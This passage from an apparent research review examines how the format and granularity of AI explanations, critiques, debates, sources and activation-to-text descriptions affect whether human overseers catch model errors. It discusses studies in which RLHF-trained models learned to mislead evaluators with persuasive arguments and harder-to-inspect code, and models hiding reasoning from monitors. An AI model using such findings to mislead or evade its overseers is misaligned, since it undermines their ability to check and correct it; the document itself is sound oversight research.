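On those averages, if a piece of reasoning had ten errors, ReasonDiag would find eight of them and flag about 26 sentences, while the simple prompt would find six or seven and flag about 15. In 4 of the 13 cases, fewer than one in ten of ReasonDiag's flags was right. The researchers accepted more false flags in order to miss fewer errors, since a user can dismiss a false flag but may never find an error the tool missed. This is reasonable if users examine each flag. Many false flags come in clusters, because one wrongly flagged step casts doubt on everything that follows from it, so a user can sometimes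 dismiss a whole cluster at once.

Nobody has yet measured whether the tool improves error detection. Sixteen people tried it on two examples and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. The researchers conclude that it helps users identify errors, but they had no comparison group and did not report how many errors people found.

Some participants struggled with the diagrams. One said that with many connections it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which". Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to giving every sentence its own node, even for trivial operations, and plan to merge simple steps while keeping complex ones separate. This seems sensible, but merging steps could hide an error in one of them, as the agent's flowchart may have done.

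### Steps that may not have produced the answer

All of these formats present the reasoning as steps leading to the answer. The model may not have reached the answer that way, and readers are poor at telling which steps mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones, then asked people to identify them. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when most people agreed on an answer, it was right only 42% of the time.

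This matters less for someone who is checking an argument. If a solution to the bakery problem subtracts 4 rolls instead of 20, the solution is wrong however the model came up with it. But a flawed step, such as a wrong concept, does not prove the final answer is wrong. If the real cause of an answer never appears in the text, dividing the text differently will not reveal it. The lines in a reasoning graph have the same limit, since they show how the written steps are related, not necessarily what happened inside the model.

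A reader can at least test whether the written method works by applying it to a slightly altered question, as *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) does. With 6 trays instead of 5, the method in the bakery example gives (72 − 4) ÷ 8 = 8.5 bags. Half a bag suggests a mistake even to someone who doesn't know that the right answer is 6.

In a test of 1,500 solutions to GSM8K problems, solutions with the right answer gave the right answer to the altered question 77.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for those with a wrong answer. So for school maths, a model that gets the answer right usually writes a method that works, though it may not have used that method to get the answer.

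The automatic version of this check rejected 81% of solutions that used the wrong calculation. A simpler check for faulty arithmetic missed most of these. However, the new check also rejected 45.5% of correct solutions, which is far too many for it to be used alone. A person could do this check by hand, but only if the explanation gives steps explicit enough to repeat with new numbers, and a short summary usually doesn't.

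## Why does more detail often raise trust without raising detection?

More detail makes an answer look better supported, but it often gives the reader no easy way to check whether the answer is right. Researchers have offered several accounts of why readers then miss wrong answers. They seldom predicted how the size of the explanation unit would matter, so the last column of the table lists what each account implies about it.

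| Account | Why people accept wrong answers | What smaller units should do |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Checking costs more than it seems worth | Raise detection only if they make checking quicker |
| Verifiability | The explanation doesn't settle whether the answer is right | Raise detection only if they show something the reader can test |
| Persuasion | The explanation is an argument for the answer | Make people accept more answers, right or wrong |
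| False understanding | Readers think they have understood more than they have | Mislead most when they are easiest to read |
| Overload | Readers can't keep all the units in mind | Lower detection once there are too many |

### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the cost of checking against what they stand to gain. They make the argument in words, but a simple inequality captures it. Checking is worthwhile if

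k < q × d × L

Here k is the time and effort the check takes, q is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and L is what the person would lose by accepting a wrong answer.

Suppose a missed error takes an hour to repair, 10% of answers are wrong, and a check reveals 80% of errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes per answer, so a three-minute check is worthwhile. A more detailed explanation might raise the detection rate to 90% but take six minutes to go through. Checking would then save an average of 5.4 minutes, so a person who compares the time spent with the time saved will skip the check and catch nothing. If the model improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, even the original check has to take less than 29 seconds to be worthwhile.

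These quantities are the person's own estimates, and L is the loss to that person. A crowd worker on flat pay loses almost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, however much harm the same error would do in a hospital. The inequality also leaves out false alarms, which make checking less attractive.

Skipping a check can therefore be sensible. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) describe a person who is right 60% of the time and is helped by an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is the better strategy, even when that answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would rather judge people by their strategy than by whether each answer they accepted was right. That is reasonable for someone who wants good decisions on average, but an overseer's job may be to catch the rare errors.

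Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effort account in five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, suggested which of four exits a maze led to. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the path drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so the error was visible.

In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

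In the second experiment, another group read the same path as a list of words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The steps were identical, but people accepted more wrong suggestions with the list than with the drawing, and about as many as with no explanation. Changing the display therefore affected detection even though the granularity stayed the same.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They would give up more pay to get the drawn path when the maze was harder. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. A real system could mark its errors this way only if it could already locate them.

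### Does the explanation settle the question?

An explanation can be quick to read and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer.

When a system says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that states this, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But when a system calls a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, the reader still has to go through the rest of the review, which ends by calling the film terrible. Splitting the highlighted praise into smaller pieces wouldn't reveal the error.

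Explanations help most on tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous amount of searching to work out whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once. Similarly, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze can be solved, although a path that crosses a wall does not prove that no other path exists.

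Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must choose the nearest. A path to one exit, however detailed, would not show that the other two are farther away. They expect an explanation to help only if it shows the shortest path to each exit. They haven't tested this, but the example suggests that an explanation must include the information needed to check the answer, which more detail doesn't guarantee.

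To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and could have known the results when they did so. Their comparison also used overall accuracy, which can hide a change in detection.

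Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. For example, no explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will commit another crime, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened. A flawed explanation also doesn't prove the answer wrong, so a reader who spots a flaw still has to solve the problem from scratch.

### Explanations as arguments for the answer

In experiments from 2020 with 1,626 people, Bansal and colleagues compared showing only an AI's answer and confidence with showing an explanation as well. On beer reviews and law school admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, with overall accuracy on beer reviews at 89% without explanations and 88% with them. For the law questions, the researchers had written an argument for every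 wrong choice in the same style as those for the right ones.

Book reviews showed the opposite pattern. When the AI was wrong, people were about 5 points more accurate if they saw an explanation than if they saw only the AI's confidence. Most of these errors were on reviews that people judged easily on their own, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. An explanation may persuade people less when the text in front of them plainly contradicts it.

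Persuasion was probably not the only influence. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they worked, 17 said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster and may have missed errors because they skipped text.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect with GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Eighty crowd workers judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and the model's explanation gave the right verdict on 78% of them. The table shows how often the workers were right.

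| What workers saw | Model's explanation right | Model's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers did worse than chance and worse than people with no help. If disagreeing with the model's verdict counts as flagging it, the averages imply a similar ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) with explanations (0.7) and with passages (0.9), but a much more accepting criterion with explanations. People who had only the passages never saw the verdict, so part of the difference may come from seeing any verdict, whether or not an argument came with it.

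The danger did not show in overall accuracy, which was 74% with explanations and 73% with passages. People took 1 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 minutes with passages.

Showing people arguments for both sides removed most of the harm, but they could no longer simply follow a verdict that was usually right. The model also generated weak arguments for some false positions. Against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, its output presented the fact that Neptune has 14 as a contradiction. In other cases, it generated a false fact that made the wrong side convincing.

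### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments and outside evidence separately. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult trivia questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The arguments were one-paragraph explanations that GPT-4o wrote for every answer, right or wrong. The outside evidence was three links to real, mostly accurate web pages.

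| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Right answers rejected | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Criterion, c (calculated) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Sources mainly made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they only went from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing. Each change is about three times its standard error if the judgements are independent.

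The explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for wrong answers at 2.8 without an explanation and 5.5 with one. Right answers with an explanation also scored 5.5.

Four of the eight answers came with links to sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Everyone received the same pay, so on the effort account they had little reason to. When participants opened a source for a wrong answer, they rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they opened none. They chose when to look, so this difference may partly reflect doubts they already had.

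Detail did help when it contradicted the answer. One explanation said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. A shorter explanation without the population figures would have hidden the error. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction like this. People rejected 30% of the answers with a contradictory explanation and 17% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002).

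Even so, 70% of people accepted an answer that contradicted its own explanation. The contradictions had also arisen by chance in three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Si and colleagues' workers also relied on contradictions, which accounted for about 41% of the reasons they gave for correctly rejecting a wrong explanation.

### Feeling informed and losing track

People can also mistake an easy explanation for a complete one. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of simple models. For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left open.

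Participants best understood lists of how much each factor matters and pictures of where the model draws the line between its answers. They also read more into these two kinds of explanation than into the others, and those who did so were overconfident. For example, if a list showed that income matters more than age in a loan-approval model, a reader could wrongly conclude that a higher income would have got a particular applicant the loan.

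Dividing an answer into steps may create a similar impression. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its answers as at least partly explaining how it had reached them, and four of those nine pointed to the step-by-step format. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

If easy formats feel more informative than they are, people's preferences will be a poor guide to how well they detect errors. Buçinca and colleagues' participants preferred the ingredient list but caught more errors with the photographs. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, human-chosen highlights were also more popular than the software's, though they brought no significant gain in accuracy. With beer reviews, 53% of people found the human-chosen highlights useful, compared with 38% for the software's.

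If overload were the cause, the opposite would hold, and the formats that are hardest to read would do the most harm. Xuan and colleagues' results don't fit this, because people read less into the harder explanations. The long lists of concepts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study are better evidence for overload. Neither study measured whether people caught a model's errors, so the evidence that either account explains why people miss them is still weak.

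### Does it help to make people think first?

If people miss errors because they don't think hard enough, designers could make them think before they accept an answer, for example by delaying the explanation. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, these designs led people to accept less wrong advice but also less right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

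Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI-assisted writing. In each of five tasks, the AI presented a four- to six-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. The 214 participants were in four groups. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, and another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and the fourth did neither.

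People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so it is unclear whether either exercise was better than none.

A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, instead associates the assumptions exercise with less than half the odds of accurate feedback (p = 0.002), although unadjusted accuracy was highest in that group. It also reverses the difference between the faulty and sound tasks, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. If so, the corrected result would favour the exercise over no exercise.

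Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, but combining them did not clearly improve accuracy. Extra thought alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve it. The question about assumptions may have worked better than the "what if" question because it directed people to what the plan had overlooked.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot whose replies contained false information the researchers had inserted. People who kept more of it out of their work tended to read the task carefully at the start, while those who let more through often copied whole sections. Some of the latter group hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, then accepted what it had told them. They tried to check but got more argument from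 the same source instead of independent evidence. These are correlations, so careful readers may also have differed in other ways.

### What the checker already knows

Expertise affects both sides of the effort inequality. An expert can often check an answer faster, which lowers k, and notice more in the same explanation, which raises d. Fok and Weld note that a person can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. For instance, a reader judging a highlighted area on a prostate scan has to know where the prostate is and what a dark patch may mean.

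The best unit of explanation may therefore depend on the reader. A highlighted patch could be enough for a radiologist, while a lay reader would need a sentence saying why the patch matters. The lay reader can't easily test that sentence, so it may persuade them without helping them catch errors.

People who recognise a wrong answer may also be unable to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right just 10% of the time, with explanations that let people recognise every right answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy with this AI, and someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

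There is little direct evidence on expertise, since most of these experiments used crowd workers on tasks that needed no training. Workers in Si and colleagues' study often said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. But a little knowledge could also mislead them. When workers rejected a correct explanation, 46% of their reasons were personal knowledge or a guess. One worker accepted a false claim about Alcatraz because of a half-remembered tour.

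### Which accounts can the evidence tell apart?

Kim and colleagues' experiment best separates persuasion from verifiability. Explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but sources led them to accept fewer. If all supporting material worked only by persuading people, sources should also have increased acceptance of wrong answers.

Effort and persuasion both seem to play a part. Persuasion alone doesn't explain why people catch more errors when they earn more for a correct maze. Effort alone doesn't easily explain one of Si and colleagues' comparisons. People given both an explanation and the passages spent slightly longer on each claim than people given only the passages (2.7 minutes against 2.5), yet they were right less often when the explanation was wrong (43% against 54%). The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.16, by a rough calculation from the reported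 spreads).

Effort and verifiability are harder to separate, because an explanation that lets people verify an answer usually also makes checking easier. The maze results fit both accounts. People clicked fewer links when Villavicencio and colleagues marked doubt on reasoning steps, which fits the effort account but could also mean that people felt they already understood the answer. None of these experiments distinguishes that feeling from persuasion, since both would raise people's confidence in wrong answers.

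No experiment described here tested these accounts by changing only the size of the units in an explanation. A future experiment could explain the same right and wrong answers in sentences to some people and in steps to others, vary the pay for catching an error, and record how long each person spent checking. If steps helped people catch errors only when the steps saved time or the pay was high, that would favour the effort account. If steps made people accept more of both the right and the wrong answers, even after equally long checks, persuasion or false understanding would be more likely.

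## What do the results imply for overseeing models stronger than their overseers?

People overseeing a stronger model would probably benefit from comments that point to a specific fault and from quick access to the source. Both have helped people judge AI outputs in some experiments, though none shows how long a comment or marked passage should be. Training a model on human approval may make these aids less effective, because it can make wrong answers harder to recognise.

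### How far are the experiments from real oversight?

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students who spent a few minutes or less on each answer. Errors were common, and in one experiment nine in ten solutions contained one. Someone who oversees an advanced model may know the subject and have hours to check each answer, but will see errors less often.

Even expert overseers can miss most of a model's errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a group of three AI agents that rates videos of teaching. Experts who reviewed the group's ratings flagged 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but 29% of those two points off.

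Giving overseers more time isn't enough either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code for planted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs.

A smaller share of flags are right when errors are rare. If half of all outputs are wrong, the experts' rates of catching errors and raising false alarms in *EduPanel* imply that 81% of their flags are right. If 1% are wrong, 1,000 outputs yield about 4 caught errors and 99 false alarms, so only one flag in 24 is right. An overseer who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore real warnings. An experiment with frequent errors can't reveal this effect.

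The largest gap may be that the overseer knows less than the model. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language, first alone and then with a language model they could question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's own first answers were right 75% of the time (p = 0.007). Telling people about a possible bonus made no significant difference.

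The same researchers re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either did alone. They found that the people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. It also affects how to interpret the other results here, because many participants could have solved the problems themselves.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, no public document shows a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. The evidence therefore comes almost entirely from experiments.

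### Does training on human approval hide errors?

Many companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people will approve. Training then adjusts the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, training can reinforce whatever made those answers convincing.

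*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They could see the story and the model's argument for its choice. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it.

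The researchers trained the story model twice, using a reward model based on judgements of similar answers in one run and on general preferences between chatbot replies in the other. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed two simple tests.

| Before → after training | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
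| Human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of right answers barely changed in any column.

These figures suggest that people became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to accept answers. With programs, approvals and mistaken judgements both rose by about 14 points, so almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, mistaken judgements rose more than approvals, so people also rejected more correct answers. Less effort doesn't explain the change, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

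Part of the change was in the size of the pieces that people could inspect. Before training, a typical wrong program had a separate, named function for each job, and an evaluator could find the faulty one. After training, wrong programs had fewer such functions and more complicated loops. Evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests, while the more readable version from before training passed 58%.

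Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the text.

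Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and made smaller fixes. They repeated only the version with the general reward, without the human evaluations. They also found that about 35% of the programming problems were missing some text. A tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that misled people.

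In a reply printed with an earlier version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the missing story as realistic because people with limited time cannot check long articles. The setup is a reasonable model of oversight when the overseer cannot check the answer, but a poor guide to how often normal training has this effect. Their own comparison supports that reading, because when they rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

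The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, but the condition that produces it will probably become more common as models take on work that people can't check. Few experiments on highlights or reasoning steps used explanations from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to win approval in the same task. A format that works on ordinary explanations could fail on explanations from such a model.

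### Critiques that point to a fault

Unlike a supporting explanation, which gives reasons to accept the answer, a critique gives the overseer a possible error to check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) tested critiques on summaries that answered a question about a passage. Reviewers listed every fault they could find, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a language model.

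For some passages, a person wrote a misleading summary with a hard-to-detect flaw and later checked whether reviewers had found it and whether their other criticisms were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fault found | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

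The gain in detection is about two and a half times its standard error. But reviewers with help also made more invalid criticisms, because they made more criticisms of every kind. Every summary in the table had a fault, so the results do not show how often critiques would lead people to reject a sound one. On model-written summaries, reviewers found something to criticise 78% of the time with help and 54% without it, but nobody had established which of those summaries were good.

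Saunders and colleagues also found that models could sometimes recognise a poor answer without stating what was wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An overseer should therefore not take a model's lack of criticism as evidence that an answer is right.

McAleese and colleagues built a later critic, CriticGPT, which attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the answer, so the display includes localisation. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were not more complete than the critic's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

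The researchers could control how many places the critic pointed to. Their software generated 28 possible critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favours critiques that point to more places. Such critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that did not exist, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help human reviewers most. Changing the number of units in a critique thus trades missed bugs against false alarms, as changing a person's response criterion does.

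They also ran the critic on training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When people reviewed answers the critic had flagged, with its comments available, they found a serious fault in 24% of them. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison exaggerates how much the comments helped, because the 24% covers only flagged answers. It is still good evidence that a critic can help decide which answers people should review.

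Pointing to one passage works better for some errors than others. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and warn that real bugs can be spread over many lines. Missing steps are also hard to point to, since there may be no passage to quote.

No trial of critiques from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both how often people catch real faults and how often they raise false alarms. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a visual tool for finding faults in large sets of AI explanations. In a controlled study, participants found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool, but the stated result doesn't include how many sound explanations they flagged.

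Another proposal is to have people judge a critique of a critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests that this could be easier because each level shifts attention from details to general principles and turns the task into a comparison. That may help when overseers can't follow the details. But it also takes them further from the specific lines or facts that would show whether the model is right, so a weak first critique could mislead everyone who judges the later ones.

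### Summaries that open down to the source

Long outputs create a more basic problem, because nobody has time to read them in full. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes one way to divide the work. A model summarises short sections of a book, then summarises groups of those summaries until only one remains. Training starts with the summaries of short sections, and the models trained on that task help people judge the higher-level summaries.

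An overseer could use such a tree in the other direction, working from the final summary back to the text. For a book of 100 sections of 1,000 words each, the model would summarize each section in 100 words, then each group of ten summaries in 100 words, and then those ten results in a final summary. To trace one doubtful claim in the final summary, a reader would open the ten summaries beneath it, the ten beneath one of those, and then one section, reading 3,000 words instead of 100,000.

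The tree works less well for omissions. If each of the three rounds of summarising has a 90% chance of keeping an important fact, the fact reaches the final summary only 73% of the time. When it doesn't, the reader can't tell from that summary which branch to open. In Park and colleagues' experiment with short explanations, people were already worst at noticing missing steps.

The book project used its tree to train a summariser, so it doesn't show how often overseers who open the levels catch errors. A fair test would plant some errors that are visible at the top level and others that appear only as omissions. It would also record how often people open the lower levels, since many people in other experiments never opened the sources they had.

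### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong.

Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, so the judge had some evidence to weigh. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy. When judges heard from a single consultant instead, they agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. Persuasive skill therefore seems less dangerous when an opponent can respond.

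Two later trials tested debates with human judges who held prior beliefs about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and the gain was about 7 points both for people who accepted the scientific consensus and for sceptics. Among those who accepted the consensus, a single consultant lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

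*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and consultancy on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) and fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

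The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks because the group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. By a rough calculation, the debate group's final 57.6% is not reliably different from guessing (p ≈ 0.14) or from the consultancy group's result (p ≈ 0.24). The COVID-19 trial gives clearer support for debate's advantage over consultancy.

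Combining separate judgements may help more than discussion. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no measurable further gain. Judgements made with at least 75 out of 100 confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall, so an organisation could send the less confident cases to other reviewers.

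These trials still differ from error-catching because the judge knows that one side is wrong and has to choose between two statements. Someone reviewing a model's work usually sees a single answer and does not know whether it contains an error. Researchers also assigned the positions, so the wrong statement was not necessarily a mistake that a strong model would make.

### Turning a model's internal activity into text

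All of these aids depend on what a model writes, but a stronger model may write down less of what matters. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI had also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

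One response is to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the main method. One model reads the activations at some point in the text and writes a short description. A second model sees only this description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces:

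loss = 1 − cos(ĥ, h)

Here h is the original list of numbers, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If h is (3, 4) and ĥ is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the loss is 0.04. The formula doesn't use human approval, which is an advantage over RLHF. But it also doesn't directly penalise a false sentence, as long as the description as a whole allows a good reconstruction.

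*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of the common objection that the first model might ignore the activations and just rewrite the nearby text. Researchers gave the same text to three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The descriptions differed between versions, so they must have reflected something beyond the text.

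Other tests show that better reconstruction does not necessarily improve oversight. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured whether descriptions revealed hidden knowledge, showed that a hint had misled a model, or exposed an invented claim. Every measure improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse. The paper also introduced changes that reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions.

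Lindsey's team considers such translation promising, and Anthropic already uses it in monitoring, but the team doesn't think it's reliable enough to be the main defence. No experiment appears to have tested whether these descriptions help readers find faults. A fluent description of a model's "thoughts" could easily persuade readers, who have no practical way to check it against thousands of numbers. It would be safer to treat a description as a lead to test. For example, if it suggests that a hint determined the answer, the overseer can remove the hint and run the model again.

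### Which design choices have support?

The grades in this table refer to evidence that a choice helps people catch errors, not to how much people like it.

| Design choice | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Point to a specific place to check | Moderate | Critics invent faults and can miss omissions |
| Keep the source one click away | Moderate | Many people never open it |
| Mark doubt as well as support | Weak | Results conflict, and wrong marks can remove the benefit |
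| Combine separate judgements | Weak | Support comes from one small trial with two possible answers |
| Describe internal activity in words | Untested with people | Readers cannot easily check the description |
| Report missed errors separately from accuracy | Strong | Someone must know which outputs are wrong |

The first grade is based mainly on the Saunders et al. and CriticGPT studies. Neither compared a comment tied to an exact passage with the same comment about the answer as a whole, so people may have benefited mostly from learning what was wrong and little from learning exactly where.

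Several findings support giving overseers access to sources. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts with an AI assistant over-relied on it when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast between explanations and sources. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full text of the story and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. A link to a long document is probably not enough, so it should open at the relevant passage and show the surrounding text.

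Accurate marks of doubt helped people in Kamei and colleagues' experiment but not in Do and Geyer's. Designers should at least measure how often these marks are right before showing them to overseers.

The case for measuring missed errors separately from accuracy needs no experiment, because an overseer who accepts everything can be highly accurate without catching any errors. Measuring confidence isn't a substitute either. The final interface tested by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. An organisation can measure missed errors by regularly mixing outputs with known faults into the normal work, preferably faults that a model produced itself.

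### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the size of the unit of text that each displayed score covers. Researchers could collect answers from a model that outperforms the participants, in a subject where experts can establish the truth if given enough time. They would use a single method to score how well a source supports each sentence, then show half the participants those scores and the other half the average for each paragraph. Both groups would see the scores in the same colours, beside the same source.

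About 20% of the answers should be wrong, with errors the model made itself. Participants would accept or reject each answer and mark the fault in any they rejected. The main result would be the detection rate, reported with false alarms, localisation and time.

Suppose paragraph scores lead to a detection rate of 55% and the researchers want to notice a rise to 65% with sentence scores. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent judgements of wrong answers in each group is

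n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.55)² ≈ 373

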